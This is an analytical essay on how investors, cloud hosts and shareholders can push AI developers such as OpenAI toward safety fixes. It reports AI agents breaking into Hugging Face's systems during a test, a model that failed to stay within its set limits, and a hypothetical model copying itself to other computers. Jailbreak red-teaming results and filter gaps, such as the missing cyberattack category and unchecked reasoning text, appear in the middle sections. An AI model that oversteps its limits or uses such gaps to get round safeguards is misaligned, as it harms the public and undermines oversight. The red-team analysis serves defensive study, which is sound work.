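Microsoft could not have forced a safety fix in the same way. If it had wanted OpenAI to hold back a model for two months of testing, offering jobs to the staff would not have helped, because they would have had no reason to leave. Many of them also owned a share in OpenAI's profits and might have preferred the earlier launch.

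### Eight months as an observer

Satya Nadella wanted more warning of decisions like Sam Altman's dismissal. On the Monday after it, he said that "surprises are bad" and that OpenAI's governance had to change (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). He left open whether Microsoft would ask for its own director.

Microsoft settled for an observer, who could see confidential information but had no vote, even on the choice of directors, according to The Daily Star's *Microsoft leaves OpenAI board*. The role suited Microsoft because its main complaint was that it had not been kept informed. A Microsoft director could have voted, but would have had to put the charity's mission before Microsoft's interests.

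Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024), Microsoft said the role had given it insight into the board's work "without compromising its independence". It added that it was confident in OpenAI's direction and no longer needed the seat.

Microsoft's July letter came just after a public crisis over safety at OpenAI. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led its team for controlling very powerful models, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In June a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks. Microsoft could have learned about some of these problems from inside the boardroom, but its letter expressed no public concern.

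Microsoft may have raised the problems privately. OpenAI formed a new safety and security committee around the end of May. A board observer could have argued for the committee, but no public record connects Microsoft with the decision to form it, which may have been a response to the resignations alone.

Microsoft probably gave up its board role more because of competition authorities than because of anything that happened in the meetings. Bass (2024), in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*, reports that Apple dropped its plan to take a role at the same time. Apple had agreed to offer ChatGPT on its phones and computers, but had not paid billions of dollars for its expected seat. The European Union had decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, while Britain's authority was still investigating and later found that Microsoft had material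 influence. By giving up the seat, Microsoft removed one sign of that influence but also lost one way of hearing early about a safety problem.

Axios reported that OpenAI said it was setting up a new way to inform and engage its main partners and investors. The FTC staff report later described a promise of regular meetings. An investor at such a meeting can ask about a flaw, but management decides how much to tell the investor. A board observer can also hear the directors' discussions.

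### Money that depended on a new legal structure

By 2024 OpenAI needed far more money than Microsoft was willing to provide alone. The new investors disliked the limit on their returns and wanted ordinary shares in a conventional company. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, the investors could ask for their money back if the company did not change its structure within two years.

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, set a tighter condition in March 2025. It led a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not completed the change by the end of the year.

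This is the clearest case of investors using money they had not yet paid to change OpenAI. The condition was not directly about safety, though it could have weakened safety oversight. Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, the charity would have kept a large shareholding but given up control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, examined the plan. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI said the charity would stay in control.

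SoftBank accepted the new version and paid in full, which suggests it cared much more about owning ordinary shares, with no limit on their value, than about removing the charity's directors. The public officials, who had no money in OpenAI, did more than the investors to preserve its safety oversight.

Microsoft's agreement mattered too, because the change affected its existing rights. It could have used that position to ask for stronger safety reviews, and perhaps it did in private. But the published terms gave it mainly commercial benefits, including OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

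### Who gained power in October 2025

When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new operating company. The stake was worth about $135 billion, more than ten times the $13 billion Microsoft had committed. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% and the power to appoint and replace the operating company's directors, which Microsoft did not get.

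The Foundation also runs the Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general, the committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk tests. For example, if a model passed every test for help with biological weapons but kept trying to copy itself onto other computers, the committee could still order OpenAI not to release it.

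This power is more direct than that of Anthropic's trust, which can only choose directors and wait for them to act. The operating company's directors must also put the mission first on questions of safety and security, and may not weigh shareholders' profits against it. An investor could still write to the committee with evidence of a dangerous flaw, but could not expect the directors to reject a safety fix merely because it would reduce the value of the investor's shares.

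Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation and the operating company it oversees, so the two are not fully separate. If most directors serve on both boards, they may find it awkward to approve a release on one board and then block it on the other. The Safety and Security Committee is somewhat more independent of the business, because its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not vote on the operating company's board.

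In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy when it made its grant in 2017, and he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He attends the operating company's board as a non-voting observer, the role Microsoft gave up in 2024, but unlike Microsoft he also belongs to a committee that can stop a release. He was still advising the US government's AI testing centre when the Foundation appointed him, so he will take no part in the centre's matters involving OpenAI or in its testing of any model.

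The restructuring changed another safeguard. Under the old agreement, OpenAI's board could decide by itself that the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft would then lose its rights to the new technology. The charity could in theory have used this power to keep a very dangerous system away from Microsoft.

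Since October 2025, an independent panel of experts has had to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. This protects Microsoft against a board that might announce AGI just to escape the contract. The panel has no power to judge whether a system is safe to release. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and covers models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say publicly what those guardrails are or who decides whether they are good enough.

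### New terms and new investors in 2026

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their agreement again. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress, so the panel's decision about AGI matters less.

Microsoft has less influence as a distributor than it did in 2022, when OpenAI would have had no other large cloud on which to sell an unsafe model that Microsoft refused to host. In 2026 a customer could get the model from Amazon instead. Microsoft can still protect its own customers by refusing to host an unsafe model, but it would find it harder to make OpenAI fix it.

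Amazon became one of those alternatives when it agreed to invest $50 billion, with $15 billion to be paid first and the other $35 billion once OpenAI had met certain conditions. Press reports said these included listing OpenAI's shares or reaching AGI. If the reports are right, OpenAI receives the larger payment for growing or advancing quickly, and the published terms don't require anyone to check its safeguards first.

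The table compares these deals with the 2017 grant. Only the grant openly paid for influence over safety.

| Funder | Money | What the funder obtained or required | Published link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | $30 million | A board seat for a few years | Main reason for the grant |
| Microsoft, 2019 to 2023 | $13 billion | A share of profits, cloud sales and rights to the models | A joint review of new models from 2021 |
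| Investors in the October 2024 round | $6.6 billion | A new legal structure within two years | None |
| SoftBank and partners, 2025 | Up to $40 billion | A new legal structure by the end of 2025 | None |
| Amazon, 2026 | Up to $50 billion | Shares and a larger cloud business, with later payments subject to conditions | None |

OpenAI may have made private promises to investors, since anyone about to invest $30 billion would normally ask detailed questions about risk. But OpenAI had so many willing investors by 2026 that no single one could demand much. If Amazon had insisted on a month of outside testing before each release, OpenAI might have looked for the money elsewhere.

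### After the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's failures in the summer of 2026 gave its investors an obvious reason to complain. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks.

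In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the limits set for it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters repeated.

No investor is publicly known to have demanded a fix after either event. Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia together had well over $100 billion invested or promised, but none appears to have publicly threatened to withhold money or stop selling OpenAI's models. Amazon came closest in September, when it called for rigorous testing, but it addressed AI developers in general.

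Investors may have had little reason to complain publicly. OpenAI had just announced a pause, so demanding one would have gained them little, and a public complaint could have reduced the value of their stakes. They were also badly placed to find these problems. Amazon could test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had put it on sale. But the break-in at OpenAI started inside one of the company's own tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public, so no cloud company had a product to examine or withdraw.

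Private pressure could easily have left no public trace. Nadella might have called Altman, or Microsoft's security staff might have asked for better barriers around the agents before supplying more computers. An investor could have delayed signing a funding round for a week until OpenAI answered its questions. If any of this led OpenAI to retrain a model, outsiders would have seen only a later release date and a statement about OpenAI's own commitment to safety.

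The silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. If there was an even chance that some investor pressed OpenAI privately, and one in five such efforts would reach the press within a few months, hearing nothing should lower that chance from 50% to about 44%. The silence is better evidence against the more drastic steps, because customers would soon have noticed if Microsoft or Amazon had withdrawn one of OpenAI's main models.

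The text messages from November 2023 show how long private influence can stay hidden. Reporters knew at the time that Microsoft was helping Altman return, but what its executives had written about the new directors became public more than two years later, and only because Musk had sued both companies.

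## Which parts of a model's behaviour can an investor change?

An investor that only owns shares cannot directly change any part of a model's behaviour. A cloud company that hosts the model can change what its own customers can do with it, often without the developer's help, because it runs the software between the customer and the model. The model itself is much harder to change, even for the developer.

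### Four layers of control

A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. To stop a model from writing malicious code, engineers usually train it on more examples of good and bad answers, because they can't simply look up the weights responsible and correct them. This training may also change the model's answers to questions the engineers never considered.

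Most products also give the model written instructions, often called a system prompt, before the user's first message. A bank might tell its chatbot to discuss only the bank's own accounts. The bank can rewrite that instruction in a minute, but the model may apply it too literally or ignore it when a customer insists.

Filters and monitors run outside the model. A filter can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user, and a monitor alerts staff to suspicious use. Access rules determine who may use the model and how much. The speeds below are rough estimates.

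| Layer | Who can change it | Likely speed | How precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The developer, and sometimes a customer training its own copy | Weeks or months | Poorly, with side effects that are hard to predict |
| Written instructions | The developer, and any company building a product on the model | Minutes to days | Easy to word exactly, but the model may not follow them as intended |
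| Filters and monitors | The developer, the cloud host and the company building the product | Hours to adjust, often weeks to train a new one | Fairly well on a narrow subject, with some false alarms |
| Access rules | Any company that sells access, for its own customers | Minutes to days | Exactly as to who gets in, but not what they do afterwards |

### Filters in the investor's cloud

Microsoft puts its own filters around the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud service, Azure. These separate classifiers look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity of each from safe to high. By default, they block only content rated medium or high. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* explained in 2024 that only approved customers could turn the filters off completely. Microsoft could therefore set a minimum standard for most of its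 customers without asking OpenAI to retrain its models.

The filters also make their own mistakes. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a programmer complained that Azure had blocked a harmless French sentence about whether a chatbot should address people formally or informally, labelling it as sexual content of medium severity. Making OpenAI's model more polite would not have fixed this, because the error was in the filter.

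Amazon leaves more of the choice to customers. Its Bedrock service offers Guardrails, a set of filters that each customer configures and attaches to its requests, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank using them to stop its assistant from discussing investments. When AWS launched Guardrails, it described the service as an extra level of control "on top of any protections built into foundation models".

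Guardrails help a bank that worries about what its chatbot will tell the public. They do much less to stop a criminal who opens his own Bedrock account, because he has no reason to attach a filter that blocks his requests. To stop him, Amazon would need a filter that customers can't remove, or staff who review suspicious use, as it now has for Claude Fable 5.1.

Both companies' filters also have gaps. None of Azure's four main categories covers cyberattacks, so a request for help breaking into a hospital's network might get through unless an additional filter or the model's own training stopped it. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Guardrails do not check reasoning content, the text some models write while working out an answer. A customer that showed this text to its users might show them something the filter had not examined.

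### The limit on Bing conversations

Microsoft used all the outer layers when it launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes how the company wrote instructions for the chatbot, added classifiers, admitted people gradually from a waiting list and made them sign in. Microsoft had also been testing GPT-4 with OpenAI since late summer 2022, deliberately trying to produce harmful answers.

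These preparations did not prevent Bing's strange and sometimes rude replies. After the first week, Microsoft said these replies tended to appear in conversations of 15 or more questions, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft then limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that most people found their answer within 5 turns and that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

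Users complained anyway, and the following week Microsoft raised the limits to 6 per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. The limits later rose to 15 and 150, then to 20 and 200 by 25 March, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

Microsoft could impose the limit alone because counting turns required no change to the model and no understanding of why long conversations went wrong. But a user could still get a bad answer in the first five turns, and people with a good reason for a long conversation had to keep starting again. The later limit of 20 turns was above the length at which problems had first appeared, so by then Microsoft was presumably relying on other improvements or had decided to accept more risk.

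The limit applied only to Bing, so it would not have affected people who used GPT-4 through another company's product. An investor such as SoftBank, which does not host OpenAI's models for the public, has no such filters to adjust.

### What Grok's owner could not control

An owner that controls the developer can order changes to every layer, including the weights, but still can't be sure how the model will behave. Elon Musk controlled xAI in July 2025, when, on his social network X, its chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made generalisations about people with Jewish surnames.

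xAI blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The instructions led Grok to match the tone and context of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains. Matching someone's tone sounds harmless if the person is cheerfully discussing football. When the person is a neo-Nazi, the same instruction can produce antisemitism.

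The update ran for 16 hours before xAI switched Grok off. xAI then removed the old code, reorganised the system and promised to publish the new instructions. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI had already said on 8 July that it was acting to ban hate speech before Grok posted. This probably meant filtering Grok's answers.

xAI said the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. The company had a reason to prefer that explanation, because it had launched a new model, Grok 4, a few days earlier. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought xAI had probably begun using the new model early and would need to retrain it. She called filters and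 edited instructions "Band-Aids", according to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

Ringer spoke before xAI published its explanation, and she had no inside information. But the weights probably mattered even if xAI was right about the instructions. A model with stronger training against antisemitism might have refused to match the tone of an extremist post.

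Instructions are also easy for the wrong person to change. In February 2025 an xAI engineer told Grok to censor posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation, and in May an unauthorised change made it bring up "white genocide" in conversations, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. xAI promised to control more tightly who could edit the instructions and to monitor the results constantly, but two months later the old instructions went live. An investor that persuades a developer to add a safety instruction should therefore also ask who can remove it and how quickly anyone would notice.

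### What "fix the jailbreak" could mean

Suppose someone gets a model to write a password-stealing program by disguising the request, and an investor tells the developer to fix the jailbreak. The developer could block that exact wording within an hour, but the person could reword the request. The developer could also train a classifier to recognise the disguise in any wording, though this would take longer and might block honest people whose requests look similar. Or it could try to ensure that the model never helps anyone steal a password, however they ask, but nobody knows how to guarantee that.

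The dispute over Fable 5 involved ambiguity about how much its safeguards should block. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and Anthropic eventually blocked one bypass technique. To make a clear demand, investors have to specify how much the safeguards should block and how many harmless requests they may refuse by mistake.

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can refuse many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 95 of the malicious requests and wrongly refuses 0.05% of the rest will refuse about 5,000 harmless requests a day, or more than 50 for every malicious one it stops.

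Suppose a stricter setting catches 99 attacks but doubles the false alarms. The developer would refuse another 5,000 legitimate requests a day to stop four more attacks. This might be worthwhile if the attacks could help someone build a biological weapon, but probably not if they would only produce spam.

### How well the best defences work

Some of the most detailed public evidence on these trade-offs comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work but has also published many of their failures. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution. They had a language model generate thousands of examples of each, and used these to train one classifier to check requests and another to check a model's answers as it wrote them. The second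 classifier could stop an answer partway through if it detected something dangerous.

The researchers then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants were offered up to $15,000 to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

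But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical to sell. The researchers built a more practical version aimed at chemical weapons and ran an automated test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from its training. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. It also refused noticeably more harmless questions about chemistry.

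The classifiers prevented many more attacks than the model's own safety training did. On a sample of prompts from the human attackers, training the model to refuse harmful requests reduced the success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding the classifier on requests lowered it to 2%, and adding the one on answers lowered it to 0.5%. An investor worried about weapons might therefore achieve more by asking for better classifiers than for better safety training.

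Later attackers had more success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found 13 serious weaknesses in this generation of defences in 695,000 attempts. Four let an attacker get answers to every target question in at least half the normal detail. The researchers responded with a system that judges each answer together with the request behind it, because an answer can look innocent on its own.

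The new system first checks the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, and sends only about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier. This made it about 40 times cheaper to run than an earlier version that sent every conversation to the larger classifier. In a trial on a month of real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. A cloud company that sees only the text passing in and out of the model could not add such a check itself, because the check needs access to the model's internal activity.

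People spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts attacking the new system and found one serious weakness. Nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in even half the detail. This is a good result, but a rate calculated from one weakness is uncertain. If the new system were no better than the old one, attackers would find 3.7 weaknesses on average in the same number of attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

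Cunningham and colleagues say that no defence is perfectly robust, and that experts working outside the reward programme completely broke an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools. Weapons are also a relatively easy subject to filter, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent. Programmers look for security flaws in their own software every day, so a filter against cyberattacks is likely to interfere with legitimate work more often.

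### What independent testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, has tested models from many developers. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 systems and found weaknesses in the safeguards of every one it had tested. It says these weaknesses included universal jailbreaks.

The institute also found that some safeguards had become much harder to break. Its experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The extra time could discourage a casual attacker, but a well-funded group could keep trying. The improvement did not extend to every model or every kind of harmful request, so an investor can't assume that a developer with strong safeguards against biological misuse has equally strong ones against hacking.

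In spring 2026, for example, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

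### Demands an investor can check

An investor can most easily check whether a developer has met a demand when the demand is to withdraw a model. The investor can try to use the model an hour later, and both companies will agree on whether it is still available. The investor can check a limit on access in much the same way, for instance by opening a new account and trying to get past the limit.

A demand to add a filter takes more work to check. The investor can send the same harmful and harmless requests before and after the change and count how many the filter blocks. Microsoft tested Bing in a similar way. A program played the part of users, and GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations after Microsoft had checked that its labels agreed with people's. The investor and the developer should agree on acceptable numbers beforehand, and the investor should keep its test requests secret so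 that the developer can't train the filter on them.

Even a perfect score in such a test leaves some doubt. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker may also find a better technique than any the testers tried.

An investor can also ask the developer to publish a test result, good or bad. This may be more useful than requiring it to pass a test, which gives it a reason to choose an easy one. The published result should say who did the testing, how long they spent, which version they attacked and how many harmless requests it refused. The testers should also attack the final version after any repairs, as the GPT-5.5 case shows. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with the UK AI Security Institute on testing safeguards,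 so a large investor can find outside experts to help it judge the results.

An investor that asks a developer to make its model trustworthy has no reliable way to check whether the developer has succeeded. A model could pass every existing test and then fail when someone invents a new jailbreak or gives it an unfamiliar task. The investor could ask for promises it can check, although a developer could keep them all and still release a dangerous model. These promises might include an outside test before every release, a reply to each reported flaw within two days, and withdrawal of the model if a universal jailbreak remains unfixed for a week.

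## Can shareholders force a change by resolution or lawsuit?

Shareholders in a listed company can ask for promises like these, such as an annual report on safety tests, by putting a resolution to a vote. They have done this repeatedly at large technology companies since 2023. None of the main AI resolutions has won a majority, and almost all of them asked for a report or a change in oversight rather than a change to the product. Lawsuits can cost a company far more, but they usually begin after the harm has happened and end in a payment.

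### How a resolution reaches the ballot

Before its annual meeting, a listed American company sends shareholders a proxy statement listing the items they will vote on. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, requires the company to include a shareholder's proposal unless one of 13 exceptions applies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). The rule or its predecessor has existed since 1942. It saves small shareholders the cost of sending their own proposals to all the other shareholders.

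A shareholder may file a proposal after holding at least $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three, provided the shares carry a vote on the proposal. Someone with a few thousand dollars of Anthropic's Class A shares could therefore ask the company for a report on jailbreaks after three years, but Amazon could not do so with its non-voting shares, which were worth about $161 billion at the listing price.

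One exception covers a company's "ordinary business", the everyday decisions that managers make. If a shareholder asked Microsoft to retrain a chatbot so that it refused to write malicious code, Microsoft could argue that this was an ordinary decision about a product. A request for a report on how AI might spread false information during elections has a better chance, because the SEC has traditionally allowed proposals about important public policy questions.

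Another exception covers proposals on matters that state law does not let shareholders decide. Since state law puts the board in charge of the business, a resolution that orders the directors to act may be improper. Shareholders therefore usually write their proposals as requests. The board may ignore a request even if most shareholders support it, though the directors might then lose votes when they stand for re-election.

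### The SEC steps back

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal would ask the SEC's staff whether they agreed. In February 2025 the staff issued guidance that made it easier to exclude proposals on social issues. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and Pustulka, 2026) explains that the staff stopped judging most of these disputes that November. During the 2026 season they sent a letter of no objection to any company that declared it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out, without checking that claim.

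In August 2026 the staff stopped sending those letters too. A company must still file its reasons at least 80 days before its final proxy statement, and a shareholder who disagrees can go to court.

Amazon's ballot shows the difference this made. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, but four of them still went to a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

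Across the market, shareholders submitted 627 proposals in the 2026 season, 19% fewer than the year before, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). They also filed six lawsuits over excluded proposals, though hardly any had been filed in the previous half century. Three ended in settlements, one favoured the shareholder, and two mostly favoured the companies. AT&T, for example, agreed to put a proposal about workforce diversity on its ballot soon after several New York pension funds sued.

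On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. ESG Dive reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has complained that advisory proposals take up managers' time and often have little to do with the company's business. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains that without the rule, a shareholder would generally have to prepare and distribute separate voting papers, unless state law or the company's own rules provided another way. That would probably be too expensive for a small religious order, though a foundation with a large budget could do it.

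The public comment period on the SEC's proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8 ended on 20 November. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner considers approval likely, since Republicans hold every seat on the commission, but expects that opponents may sue (*SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*, 2026). Some commenters told the SEC that companies would face more shareholder lawsuits if it rescinded the rule (Corso, *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits*, 2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026).

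### What shareholders have asked for

The table groups some of the main AI resolutions by what they requested. The percentages are shares of the votes cast, including founders' votes.

| Company and year | Request | Type | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Assess the risk of misinformation from generative AI | Report | 21% |
| Apple, 2024 | Disclose how it uses AI and any ethical guidelines | Report | 37.5% |
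| Microsoft, 2025 | Assess whether its checks catch customers who use AI to abuse human rights | Report | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Explain its oversight of the data used for AI | Report | 13.4% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Explain how AI data centres affect its climate targets | Report | 18.4% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Assess the risks of improperly obtained AI training data | Report | 12.3% |
| Meta, 2026 | Assess the same risks | Report | 10.2% |
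| Meta, 2026 | Have the board oversee an assessment of data protection in AI chatbots | Oversight | 6.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | Oversight | 3.7% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Create an AI advisory council focused on workers | Oversight | Almost none |

None of these resolutions would have required a company to change a model, add a safeguard or delay a release. Companies can exclude requests about products, so shareholders may ask for a report even when they want a safety fix. A report can still reveal a problem that leads to a fix, but the company writes the report and chooses what to measure.

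The activist investment firm Arjuna Capital led the campaign for the Microsoft resolution on misinformation, and Krist Novoselic, the bassist of Nirvana, presented it, according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI five months after the vote. But it had promised the White House such a report the previous July, so the resolution was probably not the reason.

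The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, made the request at Apple. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the training-data proposals at Alphabet and Meta. Groups with different politics are therefore concerned about AI, though they might not agree on what a safe model should refuse to do.

Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The decline does not prove that investors care less about AI, because the number of proposals reached double figures for the first time and some of the newer ones made unusual requests. But BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage shares for millions of savers, have also reduced their support for environmental and social proposals, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy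 Use and Climate Goals* (2026).

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has been more willing to oppose management. It publishes most of its votes five days before a meeting, which gives other investors time to consider its view. The fund expects boards to take responsibility for the risks of AI, and it supported the Apple resolution. In 2025 it also backed a request that Microsoft report on its data centres in countries with serious human rights problems. Even with the support of one of the world's largest investors, that proposal received just over 27% of the vote, far from a majority.

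### How Microsoft responded to a quarter of its shareholders

The resolution on customers' misuse of AI came closest to addressing the safety of a service in use. In it, shareholders asked the board to assess how well Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses this misuse, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, an entry in an international investor network's database. The request followed reports that the Israeli military had stored surveillance data about Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud.

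Microsoft initially found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people. After journalists reported details, it reviewed the matter again and confirmed that the military had stored the data. In September 2025, it disabled some services for the unit involved. This changed who could use its products, but it happened more than two months before the vote.

In June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of the review. In Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the proposal's supporters criticize the summary for not explaining the methods or saying whether the military used the data to choose targets. They have filed the resolution again, and Microsoft's shareholders will vote on it on 8 December 2026. The group now holds more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) reports that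 the board opposes all four shareholder proposals on the ballot.

Vote results also don't show some successes, because a company may agree to a request and persuade the shareholder to withdraw it. HCA Healthcare, an American hospital company, changed the written duties of its patient-safety committee after shareholders asked that the committee review staffing levels. An AI developer could quite easily change a committee's written duties to cover jailbreaks. Shareholders would then need to find out whether the committee's discussions led to any fixes.

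### What a founder's votes hide

A founder's majority stake can make a proposal look much less popular than it is among other shareholders. Suppose the founder holds 61% of the votes and opposes a proposal that receives 15% of all votes. That 15% comes from the remaining 39%, so about 38% of the votes outside the founder's control supported the proposal.

The next table shows this calculation for three listed companies, assuming that everyone votes. Glass Lewis gives the figures for Alphabet's and Meta's 2026 meetings. Texas Lawbook takes Musk's share from the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

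| Company | Who controls it | Share of all votes | Support among other holders if 15% of all votes are in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.9% | 32% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 38% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 85% | 100% |

Musk holds 85% of the votes at SpaceX, so he can defeat a resolution that every other shareholder supports. Anthropic's founders have a similar advantage through their Class F share.

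Many outside shareholders do not vote, which makes the founder's share of the votes cast even larger. *Meta AGM Results* recalculates Meta's 2026 results without Zuckerberg's shares. Support for the training-data proposal rises from 10.2% to 32.9%, and support for the chatbot proposal rises from 6.6% to 21.3%. These figures imply that Zuckerberg cast about 69% of the votes. His share was that high because roughly three in ten of the other votes went unused.

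Neither AI proposal would have passed without his votes. The same calculation gives 85.2% support for a proposal to abolish unequal voting rights at Meta, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates 96% support for a similar proposal at Alphabet, excluding the shares that carry ten votes each. Outside shareholders want more power at these companies, but most of them voted against the AI proposals, so equal voting rights alone would not have produced even the reports.

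Founder control can also keep a proposal from coming back. Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a subject that shareholders have recently voted on twice if the latest vote was below 15%, or at least three times if it was below 25%. At Meta, a proposal Zuckerberg opposes would need about 64% of the votes he does not control to reach 25% of the total, so one that most other shareholders support could still fall short. The training-data proposal received 9.9% in 2025 and 10.2% in 2026, so Meta could probably leave it off the next ballot.

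### Suing over misleading statements

Shareholders who lose a vote may still be able to sue. If a company knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement about something important to investors, people who bought shares because of it can claim their losses under federal securities law.

For example, a developer might announce that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in its new model, when they had found two. An investor buys 1,000 shares at $100, and the price falls to $80 when the truth comes out. The investor could claim up to $20,000. The money would come from the company or its insurers, and the court would not normally order the developer to repair the model. Still, the threat of such claims gives a listed developer a good reason to be honest about its safety tests.

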